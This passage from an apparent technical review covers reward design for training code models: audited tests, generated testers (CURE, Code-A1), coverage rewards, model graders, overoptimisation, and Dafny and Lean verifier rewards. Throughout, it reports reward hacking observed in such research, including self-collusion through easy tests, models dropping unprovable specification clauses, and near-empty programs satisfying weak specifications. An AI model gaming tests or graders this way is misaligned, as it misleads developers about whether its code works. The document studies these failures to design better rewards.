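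How much the audit affects final scores is less clear. Liu, Wang and colleagues had already raised Qwen3.5-4B from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified by training on 3,606 tasks with their original, unaudited tests. A run on the audited tasks reached 65.0%. But they used Verified to choose checkpoints, and on SWE-bench Pro, which they held out for the final test, both models scored 38.3%. On a second version of Pro, the model trained on audited tasks scored slightly lower (59.7% against 60.5%), though it did better on the Python tasks. The two runs also used different data sources and slightly different settings. Most of the team's comparisons, including these, use a single run each.

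Even with good tests, the training reward isn't a safe guide to when to stop training. In the run on audited tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model's held-out score peaked at step 250 and fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 steps, while its reward hardly changed. The reward calculation treated every retired task as permanently solved. When the team rescored a sample of retired tasks, the model passed about 95% at step 350 but only 85% at step 500, so it was forgetting how to solve some of them. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks showed almost no such loss.

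A test suite checks only the finished code, but training reinforces everything the model wrote along the way. If an agent writes a malformed command, receives a hint from the surrounding software and then fixes the bug, the reward reinforces the malformed command too. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained on 160 solvable tasks for many epochs to look for such problems. Training with a public recipe that had no penalty for malformed commands collapsed by epoch 11. Withholding the reward from invalid attempts delayed the collapse only until epoch 42, because the software that reads commands silently repaired some of them. Checking the model's raw output as well prevented the collapse. After further fixes to the training system, about 96% of the model's attempts on the 160 tasks succeeded.

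### Rewarding tests that tell programs apart

Good tests are scarce, so several groups train models to write them. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) names two properties a test suite needs. It must be *sound*, meaning a reference solution passes, and *discriminative*, meaning plausible wrong programs fail. A model can easily earn a reward for soundness alone by writing trivial tests.

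*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and unit tests. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each task, and the trainer runs every program on every test. The trainer also runs the programs on the dataset's own tests and counts a program as correct if it passes all of them. Programs can earn partial credit, because their reward is based on the number of the dataset's tests they pass.

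The reward for a generated test depends on how it treats the programs:

- If every right program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any right program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose a batch for the first-position task contains four programs: two correct versions of `find`, the version that returns the last position, and the one-liner that returns `min(len(a), 1)`. The last column shows a simpler reward, which is 1 if all correct programs pass and 0 otherwise.

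| Generated test | Right programs | Last-position | One-liner | CURE's reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5], 5 → 1 | pass | passes | passes | 0 | 1 |
| [5], 5 → 0 | pass | passes | fails | +1 | 1 |
| [5, 5], 5 → 0 | pass | fails | fails | +2 | 1 |
| [5, 5], 5 → 1 (wrong) | fail | passes | passes | −2 | 0 |
| [2], 7 → −1 (wrong) | fail | fails | fails | 0 | 0 |

CURE's reward gives different scores to the trivial first test and the revealing third one, which the simpler reward scores the same. It also penalizes a wrong test most when wrong programs would pass it.

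The formula comes from a small probability model. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is right, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. If right programs pass every right test and fail every wrong one, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

This is Youden's index $J$ for a single generated test. If $\mu$ is positive and the tests err independently, ranking programs by the number of tests they pass will put correct programs above incorrect ones, given enough tests. Tests written by one model probably share some misunderstandings, so the ranking is likely to improve more slowly than the formula suggests, or to stop improving before it is fully correct.

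Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 350 steps on 4,500 CodeContests problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, training raised the share of generated tests that were correct by 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of a single program by 5.3 points. When the program that passed the most generated tests was chosen from 16 candidates, training raised accuracy by 9.0 points. Qwen3-4B, which was much stronger before training, gained only about 1.5 points on single programs.

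The researchers also measured how well the generated tests catch wrong programs. After 100 training steps, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests with the simpler reward and 36.5% with CURE's reward. This is a meaningful improvement, but a correct test still lets through more than a third of wrong programs on average.

In a further experiment, tests generated by the trained 4-billion-parameter model served as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the results were comparable to those from training with the dataset's own tests. This suggests that generated tests can replace existing ones, but not that they work better.

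Because CURE relies on the dataset's tests to decide which programs are right, its tester will have difficulty surpassing them. If those tests accept the last-position program, the test ([5, 5], 5 → 0) fails a program that counts as right, so its reward can't be positive, however good the test is. The tester can learn to find bugs that the dataset's tests catch, but it gets no positive reward for finding bugs they miss. The audits showed that CodeContests' original tests accept a sizeable share of wrong programs.

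### A coder against a tester

CURE's tester receives only the task description. A tester that also reads the program could target its weak points, but this is risky when one model writes both the code and the tests. The model can write easy tests for its own code, and the reward for passing them makes up for the reward it loses for weak testing. Wang, Yan and colleagues call this *self-collusion*.

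Code-A1 trains two separate models with opposed rewards, which prevents a model from raising its own reward by writing easy tests. The coder earns more for passing tests, and the tester earns more when the coder fails. An easy test lowers the tester's reward, and the coder's gain goes to a different model.

Opposing rewards for the coder and the tester can lead the tester to write tests that no program could pass. To prevent this, the trainer runs every test on a reference solution. It discards tests that crash or repeat an earlier one, and if the tester predicted the wrong result, it substitutes the reference solution's output. Using the reference output also helps because models that read faulty code tend to copy its bugs into their tests.

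The trainer keeps a "Mistake Book" for each task, a list of tests that earlier programs failed. Let $h$ be the share of these old tests that a program passes and $n$ the share of new tests. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{coder}} = \frac{h+n}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{tester}} = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{h-n+1}{4}$$

where $v$ is the share of the tester's tests that were valid as written. If a program passes 80% of the old tests and 60% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests were valid, both models get 0.70. If the tester writes easier tests that the program always passes, the coder's reward rises to 0.90 and the tester's falls to 0.60.

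The experiments trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on 9,688 hard problems from the KodCode dataset. One baseline was training on the dataset's fixed tests, and the other was self-play, in which one model writes both the code and the tests but can't see the code when it writes the tests. The table shows average accuracy on three code benchmarks.

| Parameters | Before training | Fixed tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
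|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but it led the fixed tests by only 0.4 to 1.0 points, with the smallest lead for the largest model. The paper calls the fixed tests human-annotated. This may be wrong, since He and colleagues list KodCode among datasets whose problems, solutions and tests all come from language models. If language models wrote the fixed tests, the experiment provides little evidence of how Code-A1 compares with tests that people wrote.

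Letting the tester read the code seems to help. When the tester couldn't see the program, the smallest model's average accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.0%, below the result for fixed tests. Without the Mistake Book, it fell to 55.8%, apparently because the coder reintroduced old bugs. When the tester earned reward only for valid tests, it drifted towards trivial ones, much as one would expect from CURE's simpler reward.

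The evidence on fault detection is mixed. Code-A1's testers wrote correct tests more often than the self-play models did, but with five tests their mutation scores were lower at every model size. For the largest model, the scores were 53.1% for Code-A1 and 55.6% for self-play, both above the untrained model's 51.3%. Code-A1 scores slightly higher on the paper's main measure, which multiplies test accuracy by mutation score. Mutation score may also be a poor measure of a tester that has learned to expose the coder's own mistakes. One task was to find all the different triples of numbers that sum to zero. The coder's program mishandled repeated values but still passed the dataset's tests, and the tester learned to expose the error with lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

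Wang, Yan and colleagues also used tests from different sources as fixed rewards for the smallest model. Its average accuracy rose from 51.2% to 55.4% with tests from the untrained tester, 56.2% with the dataset's tests, and 56.8% with tests from Code-A1's tester. On these short tasks, the weakest tests therefore produced three quarters of the gain from the best ones.

### Rewarding coverage

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a tester to reach more branches of a program. Their model, based on Qwen3-0.6B, reads a task and a solution and writes a test. A test that crashes gets −2, and one that runs but fails on the solution gets about −1 to −2. A test that passes gets a reward that grows with its branch coverage $c$:

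$$r = \frac{e^{ac}-1}{e^{a}-1}$$

The constant $a$ sets how sharply the curve bends. When the reward was just $c$, the model wrote tests for ordinary inputs and neglected boundary cases. The curve increases the reward for covering the last branches, so at $a = 3$, raising coverage from 90% to 100% adds 0.27 to the reward instead of 0.10. The final version also multiplies the reward by a factor that increases with program complexity.

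Training used solutions that the dataset's creators had selected as correct, drawn from a set of more than 50,000 problems. Coverage rose from 90.1% to 97.4% on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and from 61.5% to 91.6% on LeetCode problems. The share of tests that passed on the solution also rose on MBPP+, from 40.3% to 83.7%.

Shi and colleagues then used the tests to choose among several programs that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each MBPP+ task. The chosen program was correct 76.9% of the time with the trained model's tests, compared with 73.7% with the untrained model's tests and 71.3% with a random choice. The trained tests therefore detect some faults that the untrained ones missed. But training improved syntax, correctness and coverage together. When the researchers removed parts of the reward one at a time, they reported coverage and pass rates, but not a mutation score or how often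 the chosen program was correct. The experiment shows that rewarding coverage increases it, but not whether the extra coverage found any bugs. That is doubtful because coverage is generally only weakly linked to fault detection.

The published reward formula gives credit for the branches a test reaches and penalises failed assertions, but it does not reward strict assertions. A test that calls `find` on [3, 5] and on [2], and asserts only that each result is an integer, would reach every branch and earn the full coverage reward. On HumanEval+, the trained model wrote 2.4 assertions per test on average, down from 4.4 before training. Shi and colleagues regard the drop as efficient, because each redundant assertion is another chance to fail, but a model that had learned to check less would also be expected to write fewer assertions.

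The tester was trained on correct solutions, but some of the candidate programs it later reads are wrong, and it may write tests that treat their bugs as correct behavior. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests filter out incorrect code but do not reliably show that a program is correct, and suggest adding mutated code in future work.

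## Training experiments with model graders

A model grader can reward programs for tasks that have no tests, and its numerical score can distinguish between programs that get the same result on a pass-or-fail test. But training may teach the policy to write programs that the grader overrates. The policy is *overoptimised* if the grader's score keeps rising while a more reliable measure not used in training falls.

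### Measuring overoptimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements cost too much to collect throughout training, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general language requests. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and plotted the gold and proxy scores against the policy's distance from its starting point.

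They measured that distance with the *KL divergence*:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the optimised policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $y$ an answer that $\pi$ writes. $D$ is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the policy assigns more probability to answers that the starting model rarely writes. The plots use the square root, $d = \sqrt{D}$.

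The researchers compared two ways of optimising. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This changes no weights, but the selected answers still have a different distribution, with $D = \log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing from 8 answers gives $d = 1.1$, and choosing from 1,000 gives $d = 2.4$. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the fitted curves were

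$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ have different values for the two methods, but in both, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly it erodes. The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-n score peaks at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers, and falls back to its starting value at $d = 4$.

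Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$.

Policies could reach higher gold scores when the proxy was larger or trained on more labels, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a penalty for distance had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so the distance $d$ can't be used to compare the two methods.

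If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, they would only slow the gold score's rise. The gold score eventually falls, so either the errors have a different distribution or the policy has reached answers that the proxy judges badly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The second score there came from GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work often takes the proxy as given and does not examine how far from the starting model its preference data can support optimisation.

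None of these curves was fitted to code. Held-out tests could easily serve as the gold score, but the experiments on code graders mostly compare final scores rather than trace the whole curve.

### DeepSeek's argument against neural reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the best-known argument for keeping trained graders out of reasoning tasks. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, which for code meant running tests, because it had observed that neural reward models were open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining those models would also have taken substantial computation and complicated training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already argued that rule-based checks resist manipulation. This overstates the reliability of test suites, many of which accept wrong programs, but at least the comments in a program don't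 affect its test results.

DeepSeek illustrates the problem with a run in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces problems fell. The reward came from a model trained to judge how helpful an answer is. Performance fell even though DeepSeek had taken precautions when it built this model. DeepSeek-V3 compared each of the 66,000 training pairs four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths overall.

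Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern, using a gold score where this run used contest performance. But the run is weak evidence about graders of code, because the helpfulness model's training data contained no reasoning questions. It shows that optimising one quality can damage another, but not that a policy would learn to fool a grader trained to judge whether programs work.

DeepSeek used reward models for general requests only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement learning stage, because training with them for longer risked reward hacking.

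### One set of tests, two rewards

In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared a grader with the tests used to label its training data. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite existing coding questions and write about 20 tests for each. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote a solution to each question, and the researchers deleted every test that this solution failed. This left 87,149 questions with an average of 16 tests each.

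To train the grader, the researchers generated 16 programs per question with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and paired better programs with worse ones. The better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests, and its pass rate had to be more than 40 percentage points higher than the other's. The worse one had to pass at least one test, because many programs that passed none had only a small syntax error or a missing package. This gave about 300,000 pairs.

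The researchers then trained each of three policies twice, once with the grader's score as the reward and once with a binary reward for passing every test. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. BigCodeBench contains tasks that use software libraries, and its two columns show results for completing a function and for following an instruction in ordinary language. The average covers nine scores, including four that the table omits.

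| Starting model and reward | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench, completion | BigCodeBench, instruction | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 73.2 | 67.7 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 29.0 | 49.6 |
| with grader | 77.4 | 71.2 | 46.8 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| with tests | 77.4 | 68.3 | 46.8 | 40.2 | 30.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base, untrained | 53.0 | 62.9 | 45.8 | 40.2 | 28.7 | 44.4 |
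| with grader | 75.6 | 67.2 | 41.9 | 36.8 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| with tests | 78.0 | 69.3 | 48.6 | 43.2 | 28.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, untrained | 86.0 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| with grader | 84.1 | 72.8 | 50.4 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 55.3 |
| with tests | 84.8 | 71.7 | 50.9 | 43.3 | 34.9 | 55.9 |

Unit tests and the model grader worked about equally well as rewards for the two instruction-tuned models, but tests worked clearly better for the base model. Training with the grader improved the base model's results on short tasks but lowered its scores on BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench by 3 to 4 points.

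Zeng and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may explain the base model's worse results. Another plausible explanation is that the grader scored some of the base model's programs erratically. Its training data came from an instruction-tuned model and included no programs that failed every test, and a base model probably writes many such programs. The comparison also varies the pass threshold along with the type of reward, because the grader was trained to prefer programs that passed 80% of the tests, while the test reward required them to pass every test.

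The same grader was more useful for choosing among finished programs than for training. Using it to pick the best of 16 programs raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average from 55.2% to 57.6%, whereas training with it raised the average only to 55.3%.

### Graders that match or beat the tests

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a grader that does better than tests. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with verified tests, and kept the programs it wrote during training. To train the grader, they used programs that passed every test as good examples, and all other programs, plus solutions to different problems, as bad examples. They then used the grader to train fresh copies of Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. For comparison, they trained with AceCoder's grader and with Skywork, a general-purpose reward model. Results are averages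 over four benchmarks.

| Reward | Codeforces, 8B | Average, 8B | Average, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.4% | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 16.4% | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Skywork | 8.0% | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCoder's grader | 9.7% | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| CodeScaler | 19.6% | 38.6% | 43.4% |

The older graders improved both models, but less than the tests did. AceCoder's grader trailed the tests most on the hard Codeforces problems, where it improved the smaller model less than half as much.

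Zhu and colleagues also describe two safeguards. Before the grader reads a program, software checks that the answer contains a single block of code and that the code parses. Answers that fail get a reward of 0. The grader's raw score $z$ can be negative, so a broken program could otherwise get a higher reward than a valid one. The researchers therefore replace $z$ with $\ln(1+e^z)$, which is always positive. For example, a valid program with a raw score of −2 gets a reward of 0.13.

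Adding both safeguards to Skywork raised the smaller model's average from 29.3% to 32.0%. Replacing Skywork with the new grader while keeping the safeguards added another 6.6 points, so most of the improvement came from the grader.

The source of the grader's training labels mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues trained an alternative grader on programs labelled by KodCode's automatically generated tests, it gave worse results on all three benchmarks they compared, with the Codeforces score falling from 16.0% to 11.6%. A grader trained on test results seems to inherit the tests' weaknesses.

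The claim that CodeScaler trains models without test cases needs qualifying, because although the policy's own run needs none, the grader's labels came from an earlier run with good tests. On two synthetic datasets, training with the grader also beat training with the datasets' own tests on average for both model sizes, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The grader may have benefited there from learning on DeepCoder's better tests. The experiments show that a grader can apply what it learned from good tests to new problems, and perhaps smooth the test results, but not that it can judge code independently.

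Adding 20,000 generated problems without tests raised the smaller model's average from 38.6% to 39.6%. Training on this larger set with AceCoder's grader instead produced a steady decline, and the run with Skywork collapsed as answers became extremely long and the reward dropped rapidly. Because the policy was getting worse even by the grader's scores, the Skywork run was unstable rather than a case of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

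CodeRM-NT learned without unit tests. According to its Hugging Face model card, its training rewards came from a search through possible programs, guided by a prompted language model acting as judge. The card compares training with this grader to training with synthetic unit tests, for five models on six benchmarks. Every model averaged higher when trained with the grader, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. Of the 30 individual comparisons, scores were higher with the grader in 19, lower in 8 and tied in 3.

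This suggests that test results aren't essential for training a useful grader. But the differences are small, and the synthetic tests may have been weak. The card also gives no scores from before training, so it's unclear how much either reward helped.

These experiments don't settle the disagreement with DeepSeek, whose objection concerned large-scale training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, while Zeng and colleagues trained their base model for only 80. A grader can look safe in a short run because the policy hasn't yet changed enough to exploit it.

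### Why good selectors can fail as rewards

Developers often evaluate a grader by having it choose among finished attempts, which is quicker than a training run. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that this test can mislead. They compared two graders for software engineering agents. Using either grader to pick an agent's best attempt improved success by almost the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points), but training progressed smoothly with one and collapsed with the other.

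Picking the best attempt tests only whether the top score goes to a right answer, but training uses the scores of all the attempts. Given random pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, the grader that failed ranked about 10 more in every 100 pairs wrong. It was also about three times worse *calibrated*. A grader is well calibrated if its scores match the actual chance of success, so that about 90% of the attempts it scores 0.9 succeed.

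This grader was worse at both ranking and calibration, so the experiment can't show which caused the collapse. Poor ranking seems the more likely cause under GRPO, because calibration errors affect the advantages only if they differ between attempts.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Skywork was better than a 4-billion-parameter version of CodeScaler at choosing among finished programs (41.2% against 39.8%), but far worse as a reward for training the 8-billion-parameter policy (29.3% against 37.2%). Even with the two safeguards, the policy trained with Skywork reached only 32.0%.

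Shum and colleagues trained their final grader on agents' attempts labelled by tests. The grader reads the whole record of an attempt, up to 256,000 tokens, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no" when asked whether the agent solved the issue. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could have scored only 12.5% of the attempts. Beyond about 25,000 training examples, the grader improved little at picking the best attempt but kept getting better at separating successes from failures.

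### Combining graders with tests

Shum and colleagues then added the grader's score $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward based on tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \end{cases}$$

A patch that passes the tests scores at least 1 and a patch that fails scores at most 1, so the grader can't rank a failing patch above a passing one. It mainly affects how patches with the same test result rank against each other.

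Suppose two patches pass with grader scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two fail with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards are 1.9, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which GRPO's formula turns into advantages of +1.12, +0.87, −0.87 and −1.12. The tests determine which patches get positive advantages, and the grader makes small adjustments to their size. But if all four patches fail, with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The tests alone would have left the policy unchanged, so the grader alone determines this update. That helps if the highest-scoring patch is close to a correct solution, but it may only look close, as programs did in many of the pass-rate experiments.

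Shum and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO, an alternative to GRPO, and compared four rewards. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Grader only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests and grader | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
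| Poorly calibrated grader only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with the combined reward scored 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The researchers had also used that benchmark to develop the grader, so the four other benchmarks are a better check. The combined reward gave the highest score on all four, beating tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Training with the grader alone produced faster gains at first but later gave worse results than the combined reward, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the grader's scores.

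The gain may come from the extra feedback on groups in which every attempt fails or from the ranking of patches that pass, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two. The formula also limits how far the grader can correct the test suite's errors. A faulty patch that passes the tests gets at least 1, however suspicious it looks, and a correct patch that fails them gets at most 1.

A developer can also limit when the grader's score counts. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code works, so a policy can't earn the reasoning bonus with persuasive reasoning alone. Groups in which every attempt fails therefore still provide no signal. The survey recommends basing rewards on execution wherever tests are available.

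These combinations use the grader to help the policy solve tasks. Rewarding readability or maintainability serves a separate goal, and may conflict with correctness. For example, R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so when training R1, DeepSeek added a rule-based reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly.

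A rubric that awards points for clear names or simple structure could have a similar drawback. It would also be easier to game than a rule that counts words, because a model has to judge whether a name is clear. The experiments above don't test such rubrics. They measure success mainly by running code, so they could miss a policy that had learned to write longer comments or more elaborate code to get higher scores from its grader. Detecting this would require human readers or a second grader not used in training.

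A grader could also act as a *veto*, so that a program earns the reward only if it passes the tests and the grader sees no sign of cheating. Its benefit depends on how many correct programs it blocks. Let the tests have a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a false-negative rate $\beta$. Among programs that pass, let the grader block a share $u$ of the wrong ones and a share $v$ of the right ones. The veto then changes Youden's index by

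$$\Delta J = \alpha u - (1-\beta)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.05$, $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0.1$, the veto raises $J$ only from 0.750 to 0.755. Blocking half of the wrong programs that pass the tests adds 0.1 to $J$, but blocking a tenth of the correct ones subtracts 0.095. If the policy learns an exploit that raises $\alpha$ to 0.8, the same veto raises $J$ from 0.15 to 0.455. A veto therefore helps most after a policy has started to exploit the tests. But by then training also rewards any change that gets the exploit past the grader, so $u$ may fall below 0.5.

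## Training experiments with proof checkers

Training against a proof checker is simplest in mathematics, where someone else writes the theorem and the model writes only the proof. The trainer samples several Lean proofs of a theorem and rewards each one that Lean accepts. According to Tan, DeepSeek-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof both learn this way. Developers can also add the accepted proofs to the training data, so the model progresses to harder theorems without anyone labelling its attempts. AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a later prover, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench.

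The reward fits this task unusually well because the task is to write a valid proof, which is what Lean checks. The reward is wrong only when a theorem has been mistranslated or there is a defect in or around the checker. The fit is worse for code, where the goal is a working program. A correct program without a proof gets no reward, and a proof guarantees only what the specification states. Models also have far less verified code than formal mathematics to learn from.

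### Rewarding specifications

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the specifications themselves. The model receives a Dafny program without its specification or annotations and has to add both. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 examples to teach them Dafny, then trained them with GRPO on 4,500 more.

The first version of the reward gave credit for code that compiled and more credit if the verifier accepted it. The verifier accepted more specifications as training went on, but they became weaker because the model learned to leave out clauses it couldn't prove. In `FirstPosition`, for example, deleting the clause about earlier elements also removes the need for the invariant that proves it.

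Yan and colleagues therefore added a *subset reward* for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the reference precondition and postcondition, and $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ the model's. Dafny has to prove two implications:

$$P \Rightarrow \hat P \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \wedge \hat Q \Rightarrow Q$$

The first check ensures that the model's specification covers every input the reference covers. The second is VERINA's test that the specification allows no wrong output. A specification without the clause about earlier elements fails this test. A postcondition that no output can satisfy would pass it, but then the program couldn't be verified.

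With the subset reward, slightly fewer specifications passed verification, but their quality stopped falling. The largest model wrote verifiable specifications for 14.0% of 300 unfamiliar programs that each combined several functions, compared with 8.3% after fine-tuning alone. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote at least one new, meaningful postcondition for about 8% of programs when given 128 attempts at each. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications for the training data, so a specification can match its reference and still be incomplete.

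Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, measure the strength of a specification with tests instead. They run the program on chosen inputs, and a language model changes the outputs to plausible wrong ones. A specification must first compile and verify. Its reward then depends on the share of wrong input-output pairs that it rejects. For the first-position task, three such pairs might be:

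| Input and wrong output | Specification without the clause about earlier elements | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 5], 5 → 1 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 5], 5 → 2 | accepts | rejects |
| [2], 7 → 0 | rejects | rejects |

Both specifications verify, but the weaker one rejects only a third of the wrong pairs. Unlike the subset reward, this score distinguishes between degrees of weakness. On a separate benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way showed relative gains over fine-tuning of about 50% in verification success and 26% in the share of wrong pairs rejected.

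In both experiments, the specification has to describe what the program actually does. For example, if the program returns the last position, a specification that requires the last position gets the highest reward. These rewards can teach a model to describe code precisely, but they don't measure whether the code does what it was meant to do.

### The Dafny runs of May 2026

Tan gave the model a fixed specification and asked for the program and its annotations. In the first run, Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 tasks adapted from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that compiled but didn't verify, and 0 for anything else. Programs that changed the specification or switched off verification also got 0.

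The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at the best checkpoint. That figure includes partial credit for compiling, so between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan read the programs logged for five of the held-out tasks and found that some did almost nothing. The specification for a problem about packing cowbells required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. Another specification, for a problem about the area of a farm, included a helper function that computed the answer, and the program called it.

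Neither program broke a rule. The first is a false positive caused by a weak specification. The second may well return the right answer, but rewarding it teaches the model to look for helpers instead of writing algorithms.

Tan then filtered the data by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task on how well its specification matched the description, how much of the solution the specification gave away, and how difficult the task was. Of 2,334 Dafny tasks from a wider set of sources, 1,149 passed, but only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks did.

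A model of the same size learned much less from the filtered tasks. Its held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. The reward on training tasks fell too, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Tan suggests that filtering made the reward more faithful but sparser. With the easy and exploitable tasks gone, more groups contained only failures.

The first run ended with a held-out reward of 0.539. The gap between that and 0.097 doesn't measure how much of the earlier success was false, because the second run also used tasks from other sources and a different answer format, and the filter removed easy tasks along with faulty ones.

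In a third run, a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had up to four attempts at each filtered task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. A success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced it by a quarter. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. This is better than the second run's result, but the model, the number of attempts and the reward all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the error messages.

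The model seems to have learned to write better first drafts, but not to repair them. It solved the task in 90 of 320 logged held-out episodes, 87 of them on the first attempt. In training, it later gave empty or nearly empty answers in more than half of the episodes that began with a failure.

### Rewarding each part of a proof

Ma and colleagues designed a reward that gives partial credit for unfinished proofs and penalises cheating. Their model works as an agent for up to 20 turns. It can run the verifier, read the errors, execute the program and submit several versions, and the best submission counts.

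The training software sorts proof obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions that callers must meet, safety checks such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. Before an attempt begins, it counts the obligations $N_c$ that the task requires in each category $c$. If the verifier reports $e_c$ failures in that category, the *obligation ratio* is

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\,N_c-e_c)}{N_c}$$

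where the sums cover the categories that the task uses. For writing code, the weight $w_c$ is 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety checks, and 0.25 for invariants and termination. A program that doesn't compile gets $\Omega = 0$.

The full score is

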